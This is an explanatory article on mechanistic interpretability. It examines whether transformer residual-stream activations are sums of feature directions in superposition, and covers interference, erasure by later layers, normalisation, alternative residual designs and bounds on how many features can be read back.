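# Superposition in transformer activations: are features sums of directions in a shared residual stream?

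## The residual stream, features and the claims at issue

In neural network research, superposition means storing more features in a vector than the vector has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this noun is plural" or "this text is in French". Whether superposition occurs is a question mainly about transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models. A transformer keeps one long list of numbers for each piece of text and makes its prediction by adding to those lists. Most of the individual numbers have no meaning that a person can name, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how a trained network computes its output, look for other units. The superposition hypothesis proposes that each list is a weighted sum of fixed directions, one per feature, with many more directions than numbers in the list.

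### How a transformer builds its vectors

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. Each vector is a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. The width ranges from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in the largest. The vectors then pass through alternating attention and MLP layers. A final matrix turns the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token. The numbers a network computes between input and output are its activations, and a list of them is an activation vector.

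An attention layer moves information between positions. In the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table …" (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*), the model predicts the next word from the vector at "table". To give "are" a higher probability than "is", it needs information from "keys", three words back. At each position, the attention layer assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of values computed from their vectors, and adds the result to the vector at the current position.

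An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long as d, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to d numbers. The classic function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The entries of the longer list are the layer's neurons.

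Both types of layer compute an update and add it to the vector rather than overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all layers exchange information through it. They also point out that its d entries have no special status. If the whole space is rotated, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match, the model behaves exactly as before. The longer list inside an MLP layer can't be rotated this way, because the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately. It therefore makes much more sense to ask what a single neuron responds to than what the 412th entry of the residual stream represents.

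### Features, directions and read-outs

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define a feature as a function that assigns a number to every text. That number is the feature value, zᵢ(x) for feature i and text x. It might be 1 or 0 for whether the text is a question, or a number on a scale for how favourable its tone is. On this definition features exist whether or not any model represents them. A model represents feature i linearly if it writes the feature along a fixed vector aᵢ, the feature direction, in proportion to the feature value. The activation vector is then

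h(x) ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ(x) aᵢ

where the sum runs over all m features. Garg and colleagues put an equals sign here, which suits a theorem. For trained networks the approximate version is the realistic one.

The formula is linear in the feature values, but those values can depend on the text in any nonlinear way. For example, "not bad" is mild praise although neither word is, so a model has to compute the phrase's tone rather than simply add up contributions from its words. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They say the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and only the step from features to activations is linear. One reason to expect that step to be linear is that every layer starts with a matrix multiplication, which can pick out a feature on its own if the feature always lies along the same direction.

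Picking out a feature means taking an inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For vectors of length 1, this gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 at right angles, and negative at wider angles. A linear probe applies the same operation from outside the model. A researcher collects activation vectors for texts with and without some property, then fits a vector b and a cut-off c so that b·h > c predicts the property. In Levine's sentence, such a probe at "table" would predict that the subject is plural. Steering instead changes h, here by adding a vector that makes "are" more likely relative to "is".

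If h is a sum, then so is anything that a probe reads from it:

b·h = zᵢ (b·aᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ (b·aⱼ)

The term with zᵢ is the signal. The remaining sum is interference, which Shi, Li and colleagues also call cross-talk (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). It comes from other active features whose directions are not at right angles to b.

### Five directions in a plane

A small numerical example, which Levine also uses, shows interference. Five features are represented in a space of width 2 by vectors of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart and numbered a₁ to a₅ in order around the circle. Neighbouring directions have inner product cos 72° = 0.31, and directions two steps apart have cos 144° = −0.81. Each feature is read with its own direction.

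Suppose that only feature 1 is active, with value 1. Then h = a₁ = (1, 0), and the read-out for feature 1 is 1, as it should be. Now let feature 2 be active as well. The activation becomes (1, 0) + (0.31, 0.95) = (1.31, 0.95), and the read-out for feature 1 rises to 1.31. The excess of 0.31 is interference from feature 2. The same arithmetic gives the other read-outs:

| Active, each with value 1 | Read-out 1 | Read-out 2 | Read-out 3 | Read-out 4 | Read-out 5 |
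|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| feature 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| features 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| features 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| all five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With feature 1 alone, or features 1 and 2 together, a cut-off of 0.5 correctly separates present from absent features. With features 1 and 3 it fails, because feature 2, which is absent, has the highest read-out. The sum a₁ + a₃ is exactly the vector a₂ shrunk to 0.62 of its length, so if features can take any value between 0 and 1, no method of reading the activation can distinguish that pair from feature 2 alone at 0.62. When all five features are active, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as when none are active.

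A better probe sometimes reduces the interference between features. Garg and colleagues distinguish the direction along which a model writes a feature from the direction along which a probe reads it. When only two features overlap in a plane, a probe can read each one along a direction at right angles to the other, which removes the interference entirely. This doesn't work with five features in a plane, because no nonzero vector is at right angles to all four of the other directions.

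Collisions stay rare because features are sparse, meaning that only a few of the possible features are active on any one input. If each of the five features appears independently on one text in a hundred, two or more of them coincide on about one text in a thousand. Language is plausibly sparse in this way, since a page about French cooking touches very few of the subjects it could. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a regime with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features. A space of thousands of dimensions also allows less interference than a plane, because a great many directions can be nearly perpendicular to one another, and each then disturbs the others by much less than 0.31.

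### Polysemantic neurons are a different matter

Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model may fire for both poetry and dice. Researchers began discussing superposition largely as an explanation for such neurons. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some of its neurons must be polysemantic. But a layer can also have polysemantic neurons without representing more features than it has neurons.

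Shi and colleagues give the simplest reason neurons can be polysemantic without interference between features. If there are two neurons, and feature A lies along (1, 0) and feature B along (0, 1), each neuron responds to one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and rotating back restores the original arrangement with nothing lost. The neurons are polysemantic only because the feature directions aren't aligned with the neuron axes.

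Training can also produce polysemantic neurons without superposition. The post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes a network of four neurons trained to multiply two numbers, x and y. The network approximates the squares of x + y and x − y and takes their difference. A researcher who varies x and y one at a time will find neurons that respond to either, although the problem has only two dimensions and the features are not crowded. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appear even though the network has enough neurons to give every feature its own.

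Superposition does not require neurons. The residual stream has no privileged axes, so nothing in it can be polysemantic in the strict sense, but it can still hold more feature directions than it has dimensions. The same is true of the table of starting vectors. Counts of polysemantic neurons are therefore at best indirect evidence about superposition in the residual stream.

### Where the ideas came from

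In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton and others argued that a network can represent a concept by a pattern across many units, called a distributed representation, instead of using one unit per concept. Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations* that this term covers two separate ideas: composition, in which independent features such as colour and shape combine to describe an object, and superposition. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that properties such as gender and plural number correspond to directions in the space of word vectors. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues later suggested that the vector of an ambiguous word is a superposition of vectors for its senses. The superposition hypothesis also draws on compressed sensing, the mathematical study of when one can recover a long vector with few nonzero entries from a small number of linear measurements. Elhage and colleagues combined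 these ideas in their 2022 paper, gave the hypothesis its current form, and showed superposition in small networks whose features they had chosen.

Their wording conflated two claims, as Olah, a co-author, later acknowledged in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Describing features as directions implies both that each feature is one-dimensional and that features add and scale like vectors. Olah considers the second claim more fundamental. If some features turned out to need several dimensions, most work in the field could adapt, but if features did not add and scale this way, basic questions would reopen, such as how to interpret a network's weights.

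### Additivity, superposition and accumulation

The additivity claim is that activations are approximately sums of feature directions, each weighted by the feature's value. Without further conditions, any vector fits this description, since it equals its first entry times the first axis, plus its second entry times the second axis, and so on. The claim has content only if the features are properties that can be stated without consulting the model and each keeps the same direction across inputs. Evidence against additivity would include finding that "plural" has one direction in questions and an unrelated one in statements, or that strengthening a feature changes its meaning instead of its intensity.

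An example that Olah borrows from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe shows that whether a network is additive depends on which features are chosen. Two networks represent objects that come in four colours and four shapes. One has eight neurons, one per colour and one per shape, and represents a red square by switching on "red" and "square". The other has sixteen neurons, one for each coloured shape. A linear probe can read "red" perfectly from both, since in the sixteen-neuron network it can add up the four neurons for red shapes. But only the eight-neuron network is additive in colours and shapes. Additivity requires the vectors for a red square and a blue circle to have the same sum as those for a red circle and a blue square. In the sixteen-neuron network, the two pairs switch on entirely different neurons. So a successful probe does not establish additivity for the property it reads. One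 can always preserve the claim of additivity by counting "red square" as a feature in its own right, but each feature added this way weakens the claim.

Barez and colleagues also distinguish a strong version, that linear features are the best representation of all concepts, from a weak version, that they are the best representation of some. A single solid counterexample refutes the strong version but not the weak one.

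The superposition claim is that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. The claim is false if a layer of width 10,000 represents only 3,000 features, however many properties the world has. A rotation that put every feature on its own axis would also refute it. Features are hard to count because the total depends on what qualifies as one. Shi and colleagues add the useful condition that a single decoder (a procedure that maps activations back to feature values) must be able to recover the overlapping features to a stated accuracy. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

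The accumulation claim is that layers add features one after another and that earlier features stay readable. For example, a token might be marked as plural, then as the subject of the sentence, then as a household object. Suppose a probe for "plural" works after layer 10 but fails after layer 20. If a new probe fitted at layer 20 succeeds, the information has survived but moved to another direction, which weakens the claim that features persist unchanged. If no probe of any kind succeeds there, the information is gone.

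None of these claims guarantees the next. The rotated pair of features in the plane and a model of width 10,000 with ten features at right angles are both additive without superposition. Accumulation can fail even in a model that is additive at every layer. For example, the activations at layers 10 and 20 might each be a sum of feature directions, but drawn from two unrelated sets.

Although layers only add to the residual stream, a later layer can cancel what an earlier one wrote. If one layer adds 2a and a later one adds −2a, nothing remains of either update. Elhage and colleagues reported hints of this in their 2021 paper. Some MLP neurons had output weights pointing almost opposite to their input weights, so they wrote back whatever they detected with the sign reversed. Some attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, looked mainly at the current token and seemed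 to do much the same. Elhage and colleagues suggested that these components clear space in the residual stream for later layers, though they allowed that some might delete information only under certain conditions.

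## What the transformer's equations say about addition

In every standard transformer, the residual stream vector at a token's position exactly equals its starting vector plus all the layer updates so far. This equation holds even for a network with random weights, so it can't show on its own that the stream is a sum of features. It does determine how the output score divides among the layers, but one layer's update can still outweigh or cancel another's.

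### The sum over layers

One attention layer and the MLP layer after it form a block. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the block used in Meta's Llama 3.1 models as two additions:

h′ = h + Attn(Norm(h))

h_next = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

Norm stands for normalisation, which rescales a copy of the vector before a layer reads it. The stream itself goes on to the next addition unscaled. Applying the two lines to L blocks in turn gives

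h_L = h₀ + Σₗ (Attnₗ + MLPₗ)

where Attnₗ and MLPₗ are the updates that block l adds at this position. A model with twelve blocks therefore ends with a sum of 25 vectors. In some models, such as the Pythia family, both layers of a block read h instead of taking turns. Their updates differ as a result, but the equation is the same.

Elhage and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attention layer's update is itself a sum of one vector per head, although programmers usually write it as a single large matrix product. An MLP layer's update is also a sum, with one vector per neuron. Each vector is the neuron's activation times a fixed output vector.

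### Tokens and positions carried by different matrices

In GPT-2 and similar models, the starting vector at position i is the sum tᵢ + pᵢ of a token vector and a position vector. Llama and many other recent models introduce position in the attention layers instead. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that starts from tᵢ + pᵢ and has only attention layers and no normalisation, so each term can be followed.

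Let wᵢⱼ be the weight that a head at position i gives to position j. The head reads each vector through one matrix, which typically reduces it to 64 or 128 numbers, and writes the weighted average through a second matrix that brings it back to d numbers. Let B be the product of the two matrices. After one head, the stream is

hᵢ = tᵢ + pᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (B tⱼ + B pⱼ)

Suppose that in "The keys on the table", the head at "table" puts all its weight on "keys". The vector at "table" becomes

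t_table + p₅ + B t_keys + B p₂

If token vectors represent "plural" along a direction a, attention writes the plural of "keys" into the vector at "table" along Ba. If B turns a into a sufficiently different direction, the model can keep the number of "table" separate from that of "keys". The grammatical property "plural" then corresponds to two features with different directions, and a probe fitted to a would miss the subject's number at "table".

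If a head in the next block, with matrix C, copies from "table" to a later position, that position receives C t_table and C p₅. It also receives CB t_keys and CB p₂, because the vector at "table" already contains terms from "keys". Token vectors can now reach the later position through four matrices: the identity (for its own token), B, C and CB. Musat and colleagues count (H + 1)ˡ such matrices for l layers with H heads each. With twelve layers and twelve heads per layer, that is about 23 trillion matrices, in a stream that might have 768 dimensions.

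The terms can't all have their own subspaces. Elhage and colleagues made a similar argument from neurons. Halfway through a model of fifty blocks, the earlier layers together contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers. They concluded that the neurons must communicate in superposition. But these are counts of possible messages, and neither gives the number of features the stream holds, because a head may give almost no weight to most positions and many neurons may write much the same thing.

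The expansion also treats the weights wᵢⱼ as fixed, but the head computes them from the same vectors it reads. The expansion cannot be carried through an MLP layer. A neuron that receives 3 from the token term and −2 from the position term outputs ReLU(3 − 2) = 1. If the two terms passed through separately, the outputs would be 3 and 0. There is no general way to divide the output of 1 into a token part and a position part.

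### Dividing the output score among components

At the end of the model, each possible next token has an output vector u, and its score is the inner product of u with the normalised stream. For the common form of normalisation this is

score = u · (g ⊙ h_L) / r

where r is proportional to the length of h_L, g is a learned list of scaling factors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Because r is one number for the whole vector, the score splits exactly. A component that added c to the stream contributes u · (g ⊙ c) / r. Researchers call this direct logit attribution, a logit being the score of a token before conversion to a probability.

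The starting vector makes the simplest contribution. It depends only on the current token and its position, so it can do little more than reflect which words tend to follow which. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" after "Barack". Any effect of earlier words has to come from the updates.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, applied the split to single neurons and single channels of attention heads in eighteen models. Contributions for and against the predicted token largely cancel, with those against it adding up to a median of seven times the net. The number of components that "produce" a prediction therefore depends on whether they are measured against the total of absolute contributions or against the net. The first measure gives between 3,000 and 200,000 components, while the second gives a few dozen, and 53 in the twelve-block model that Oskin trained for most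 of the experiments.

The smaller count leaves out the opposing contributions, which Oskin regards as housekeeping in the stream. An intervention supports this reading. When Oskin kept eight components at one position and set all others there to zero, the model still predicted the same token. Keeping eight random components instead did not preserve any of 115 predictions. Components at the other positions kept running, though, so the eight still had access to everything the model had computed about the earlier words.

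The effect of removing a component also differs from the component's contribution. Removing a head in block 3 changes r and every later update that depended on that head.

### Updates are not features

A vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. For example, (3, 4) is (3, 0) + (0, 4), but it is also (1, 5) + (2, −1). The layer-sum equation gives the decomposition in which each term is one component's output. The additivity claim needs a different one, whose terms correspond to aspects of the text's meaning.

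The updates added to the residual stream need not correspond one-to-one with features. One MLP update can contain both "plural" and "household object", and three heads can each supply a third of "plural". The network with one neuron for every coloured shape, which is not additive in colour and shape, could be part of a transformer without violating the layer-sum equation, because its outputs would be added to the stream like any others.

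### Is the stream linear?

Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the residual stream "has a deeply linear structure", meaning that every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through matrices. Multiplying the output matrix of one layer by the input matrix of a later one therefore gives an estimate of how strongly the two layers interact. Elhage and colleagues set normalisation aside, on the grounds that it is a fixed linear operation apart from a varying scale.

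John Hewitt, in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, objects that this linearity gives researchers much less than they often assume. The final vector is linear in the updates, with a weight of 1 on each, but the updates depend on one another. If a researcher steers the model by adding a vector v after block 10, the final vector would change by exactly v if the later updates stayed the same, but they change too, because every later layer receives a different input and responds nonlinearly.

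A stream with a single number shows the problem. Let h = 1, and let the next layer add ReLU(h − 2), which is 0. Adding v = 1 gives h = 2, the layer still adds 0, and the final change is 1. Adding v = 3 gives h = 4, the layer adds 2, and the final change is 5, so tripling the intervention multiplies its effect by five.

Hewitt adds that even a network without residual connections is "linear" in this sense, because its last vector is a weighted sum of all layer outputs, with weight 1 on the most recent and 0 on the rest. This comparison goes a little too far, since v would then survive only in the form that the next layer gives it, whereas residual connections keep v itself as a term in the final sum, alongside whatever changes it causes in later updates. Still, those changes can be larger than v or can cancel it, so knowing that v remains in the sum is of little use without measuring how large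 they are.

Part of the objection also depends on where the model applies normalisation. Hewitt's equations normalise the output of each MLP layer, so an update is not linear even in the layer's own neurons. The Llama design above normalises the layer's input instead, so the update is linear in those neurons.

Hewitt does accept that the architecture makes the output scores linear in the last, normalised vector, but he holds that the evidence for steering and similar methods must come from experiments. He does not dispute that additive changes often work, and suggests that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions that rely on addition.

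Oskin's measurements fit that suggestion. About three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of the vector it received, whatever the text. So updates in a trained model are much closer to linear than the equations require. But a linear update can still change the direction of v considerably. If a layer responds to v by adding Kv, for some matrix K, the result is v + Kv, which need not point the same way as v.

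### Normalisation and growth

Normalisation makes a feature harder to detect whenever other features grow. In its simplest form, it divides the vector by its length. If the stream is (3, 4, 0), its length is 5, and a layer that reads the first entry after normalisation gets 3/5 = 0.6. If another layer then adds (0, 0, 12), which is at right angles to the stream, the stream becomes (3, 4, 12) and its length becomes 13. The first entry of the stream is still 3, but its normalised value falls to 3/13 ≈ 0.23.

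A neuron that fires above 0.5 would have fired before the update but not after it. Since 3 and 4 shrink by the same factor, a layer can still compare the old features, but it loses the absolute strength of each.

Residual streams do grow in length from block to block. In GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, the length grows by about 4.5% per block between blocks 5 and 41, according to measurements from 2023. The stream becomes nearly five times as long over that range, so a component written at block 5 and left unchanged would have about a fifth of its original strength after normalisation. Matrices in the attention layers grow at a similar rate, which suggests that the model learned to write larger vectors in later blocks. One possible reason is that each layer receives only the normalised stream. To delete a feature, a layer would have to estimate the stream's true length, but to make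 the feature relatively small, it only has to write a larger vector.

In later measurements of Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems, however, Csordás and colleagues found that the stream grew rapidly while the updates grew more slowly. The size of the updates relative to the stream therefore fell sharply around the middle of the model and rose again only in the last few blocks. Training usually penalises large weights, which makes it harder for late layers to produce updates that grow as fast as the stream.

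How fast a sum of vectors grows depends on the angles between them. A hundred updates of length 1 add up to a vector of length 10 if they are all at right angles, and of length 100 if they all point the same way. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compared the similarity between layers in sixteen models with the similarity expected if each layer added something unrelated to the rest. In most cases the models changed less from layer to layer than this baseline, largely because their updates were correlated. This counts against the simplest version of the accumulation claim, in which every layer adds something new. Successive states look alike even when the updates are unrelated, because each state contains the one before.

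### Layers that erase

An MLP layer can overwrite its whole input, not just cancel a single earlier update. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) gives a construction that does this for any function f that an MLP layer can compute. Since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), a layer with ReLU neurons can output −x exactly. A layer somewhat larger than the one that computes f can therefore add f(x) − x to the stream, which leaves only f(x). The construction omits normalisation, which would make exact cancellation harder.

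Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found attention heads erasing an earlier head's output in a trained model with four blocks and a width of 512. They measured how much of an earlier update b was still in the stream h by calculating (h·b)/(b·b), which is 1 if b is fully present and 0 if nothing remains along its direction. For the output of one head in the first block, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second block and then dropped to 0.12 after the attention layer of the third. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91% of the earlier head's output.

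Janiak and colleagues tested whether the six heads were responding to the first one by subtracting the first head's output from the vectors that the six heads copy from. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure happens because the later heads read the earlier update and write back its negative.

This can make direct logit attribution badly misleading. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the method showed the first head favouring "bottom" over "top". But this apparent effect remained when Janiak and colleagues fed the head unrelated text. The head's output happened to align with "bottom" whatever the input, and later heads removed most of it. The result concerns one head in one small model, and they don't claim that it is typical.

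For larger models, Csordás and colleagues used a cruder measure, the cosine between an update and the residual stream it is added to. They interpret a negative cosine as erasing, zero as writing something new, and a positive cosine as strengthening what is already there. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine was mostly negative for much of the first half and turned positive around the middle. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applies the measure to more models and uses this change of sign to estimate how many layers a model effectively uses.

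The cosine between an update and the stream gives little information about individual features. If the stream is (3, 4, 0), the update (−3, 0, 0) deletes the first entry and has a cosine of −0.6. The update (−3, 0, 12) also deletes the first entry but writes 12 to the third, so its cosine is only −0.15. Csordás and colleagues point out this weakness and add that superposition may undermine the interpretation.

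Oskin followed directions through the model instead. A vector written before the second block kept about a tenth of its direction by the output, while one written in the last third kept up to eight tenths. The first two blocks move information about the input token from its original direction to elsewhere in the stream.

### Designs that change the residual connection

Some of the leading open models of 2026 no longer use the plain sum. In one alternative, called hyper-connections, each token has several parallel streams instead of one. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, write the update as

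X_next = R X + s F(q X)

The rows of X are the n streams. The weights q combine them into one input for the layer F, the weights s distribute its output over the streams, and the matrix R mixes the streams. All three can vary with the input. Unrolling the equation still gives a starting term plus one term per layer, but each term is multiplied by all the later R matrices. In an experiment with a 27-billion-parameter model, the products of R matrices amplified signals up to about 3,000 times, and training became unstable.

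Xie and colleagues fix this by requiring that R has no negative entries and that its rows and columns each sum to 1. Suppose a feature has value 4 in one stream and 0 in another, and R keeps three quarters of each stream and swaps the remaining quarter. The values become 3 and 1, then 2.5 and 1.5, and their total stays 4. With this constraint, a version of the old equation holds for the average of the streams. Each layer adds its output, multiplied by a number that depends on the input, to that average, but differences between streams can fade as the streams mix.

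DeepSeek (2026) uses this design in its V4-Pro and V4-Flash models, which have four streams according to Raschka. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. They trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams, set two streams to zero, and restored one. For one pair, restoring the first stream undid 84% of the damage on average, and restoring the second undid 59%. The streams share much of their information but are not interchangeable.

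The Kimi Team's *Attention Residuals* (2026) departs further from the plain sum to address the dilution described above, in which each layer's share of the stream shrinks as the stream grows. Every layer receives its own weighted average of the starting vector and all earlier outputs. The weights are positive, sum to 1, and depend on the token. For given weights the input is still an exact sum, but the layers no longer share one running total. An early output might have a weight of 0.4 for one layer and 0.05 for the next. A layer can also nearly exclude an output from its input by giving it a weight close to zero, without any layer having to erase it.

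A version that uses less memory groups consecutive layers, combines the outputs within each group by ordinary addition, and applies the weights only between groups. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with groups of eight layers, counting attention and MLP layers separately. Kimi (2026) uses attention residuals in Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. In such a model, a vector added to one layer's output reaches each later layer at a different strength, and it can also change the weights.

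## How many directions fit, and when they can be read back

A d-dimensional space can hold at most d directions that are all at right angles to each other. If small overlaps are acceptable, the number that fit grows exponentially with d. The number a model can use depends mostly on how many features are active at once and how the model decodes them.

### Room for nearly perpendicular directions

The overlap of two vectors of length 1 is their inner product. Garg and colleagues use a standard construction that sets each entry of each d-dimensional vector to 1/√d or −1/√d by coin toss. The overlap of two such vectors is an average of d terms, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The terms mostly cancel, so the average is typically about 1/√d from zero. That distance is 0.71 in two dimensions, but in 4,096 dimensions it is 1/64, or 0.016, which corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees.

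Much larger overlaps are very rare. The probability that a given pair overlaps by more than μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). Since m vectors form fewer than m²/2 pairs, the probability that any pair exceeds μ is less than m²e^(−dμ²/2). If this bound is at most 1, some set of m vectors has no overlap above μ, so m can be as large as e^(dμ²/4). For d = 4,096, that is about 28,000 vectors at μ = 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ at μ = 0.2.

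In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) likewise finds that estimates of a model's capacity are exponentially sensitive to the overlap allowed between vectors. Guha adds that the standard formula for random directions greatly underestimates how many vectors fit in trained models.

With more than d vectors, some overlap is unavoidable. The Welch bound states that among m vectors of length 1, the largest overlap, ignoring its sign, is at least

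√((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

For three directions in a plane, the bound is 0.5, and three directions 120 degrees apart reach it. When m is much larger than d, the bound is close to 1/√d.

The bound follows from a lower limit on the mean squared overlap. The m × m table of all overlaps has rank at most d, because the vectors lie in d dimensions, and its diagonal entries are all 1. The squared entries of such a table must sum to at least m²/d. The diagonal contributes only m, so overlaps between different vectors must make up the rest. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the mean squared overlap is at least 99.6% of its value for random directions. Training can change which features overlap, but it can barely reduce the mean below that random value.

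### A million directions in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose a model of width 4,096 has a million features with random directions and reads each feature with its own direction. Fifty features are active at strength 1. The read-out of an absent feature should be 0, but it is the sum of its direction's overlaps with the 50 active ones, each typically 0.016 in size and as likely to be negative as positive. Because the overlaps partly cancel, their sum is typically √50 × 0.016 ≈ 0.11, whereas it would be about 0.8 if they all had the same sign. In general, the noise is about √(k/d) when k features are active in a model of width d. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also finds this.

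If the model counts a feature as present when its read-out exceeds 0.5, noise has to reach 4.5 times its typical size to cause a mistake. This produces about three false positives per million absent features, and the model almost never misses an active feature.

With 200 active features, the noise rises to 0.22 and the number of false positives to about 11,800. The model also misses two or three active features. A threshold of 0.7 would cut the false positives to fewer than 800 but would miss about 17 of the 200 active features.

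The number of false positives depends far less on the total number of features than on how many are active. Going from 50 to 200 active features multiplies the false positives by nearly 4,000, while doubling the total from one million to two million only doubles them. A model with a billion features would have the same three false positives if 30 were active instead of 50.

These figures assume that features active together have unrelated directions. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, gives the example of "Christmas" and "December". These often occur together, so they can have similar directions, and each then strengthens the read-out of the other. The same overlap causes errors in a text about Christmas in July.

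### Decoding all the features together

A decoder that estimates all features together can remove interference that remains when an inner product reads each feature separately.

A colour example from *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* shows how strengths can be read back from a sum. Red, green and blue have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. Red and green, both at strength 1, add up to (0.5, 0.87), whose inner product with either direction is only 0.5. But if no colour can have a negative strength, the only combinations that produce this vector are 1 + t of red, 1 + t of green and t of blue, with t at least 0. The combination with the smallest total has t = 0, which gives the original strengths.

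A standard decoder in compressed sensing looks for combinations of features that add up to the activation and chooses the one with the smallest total strength. Another method, matching pursuit, finds the feature with the strongest read-out, subtracts its contribution from the activation, and repeats the process on what remains. A correctly subtracted feature no longer interferes with the rest. Both methods are nonlinear because what they do with one feature depends on which others they find.

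Levine states that the first method recovers every feature value exactly if the map from feature values to activations roughly preserves the Euclidean length of any list of values with at most 2k nonzero entries. This condition prevents two different lists with k active features each from producing the same activation, because their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and yet map to zero. The five directions in a plane violate the condition because some of their combinations produce the same activation. Random directions satisfy it with high probability once d exceeds a constant times k log(m/k).

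The decoder has to know the feature directions. Finding them from activations alone is a different problem, with uniqueness theorems of its own.

### One inner product per feature

Garg and colleagues ask how large d must be if the model reads each feature with a single inner product. They require an error below ε for every combination of up to k active features with values between −1 and 1, so the bound must hold even when overlaps don't cancel. In the million-feature example, the largest overlaps with any given direction are about 0.07, so an adversary could shift one read-out by more than 0.5 by choosing which seven or eight features are active.

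Keeping every overlap below ε/k is sufficient, because even k overlaps with the same sign then add up to less than ε. Setting μ = ε/k in the random construction gives a width proportional to k² log m.

No arrangement of directions does much better, even if each feature's probe points in a different direction from the feature itself. Garg and colleagues put every probe's response to every feature in a table, whose diagonal entries are close to 1 and whose rank is at most d. By a theorem of Noga Alon, if d is too small, such a table must have a sizeable entry off the diagonal. The same holds for the smaller table of any large enough group of features, so every such group contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem about graphs then implies that some probe responds noticeably to at least 2k other features. At least k of these push the read-out in the same direction, and if k of those are active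 and no other features are, the error exceeds ε.

The table below compares how the required width d grows for a million features. The theorems give d only up to a constant factor, which the figures omit, so only the growth from one column to the next is meaningful.

| Decoder and requirement | Width d grows like | 50 active | 200 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, every combination | k log(m/k) | 500 | 1,700 |
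| Inner products, a given combination with high probability | k log m | 690 | 2,800 |
| Inner products, every combination: necessary | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 6,300 | 64,000 |
| Inner products, every combination: sufficient | k² log m | 35,000 | 550,000 |

Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a bias and a ReLU after the inner product doesn't change the worst-case result. If an inner product gives an absent feature a higher value than a present one, no increasing function can put them in the right order. The limit therefore applies both to a researcher's probe and to a neuron in the next layer. Several layers in sequence might avoid this limit. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative nonlinear decoders, so a model could in principle store features more densely than any linear probe can read.

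The second row of the table is Vompa's own result. Vompa keeps the inner products but fixes the set of active features first, then draws the directions at random and asks for a high probability of success. Overlaps now cancel as they did in the million-feature example, and k² becomes k. Without other noise, the theorem requires

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. With 50 active features out of a million, an error limit of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, this gives about 7,600 dimensions. The explicit constants in Garg and colleagues' construction give about 640,000 for a guarantee that covers every combination. For 200 active features, the two figures are about 31,000 and ten million, and a model with ten million dimensions could simply give each of its million features its own axis.

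Vompa's probability is over random choices of directions, but a trained model has one fixed set, in which some combinations will fail. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* covers fixed directions that overlap little and spread evenly through the space. If features activate independently and the number active stays well below d/log m, a ReLU read-out finds exactly the active ones with high probability. For the read-out to succeed on every combination, the number of active features has to stay near √d. For arrangements that reach the Welch bound with many more features than dimensions, the limit is about half of √d, or 32 active features at a width of 4,096.

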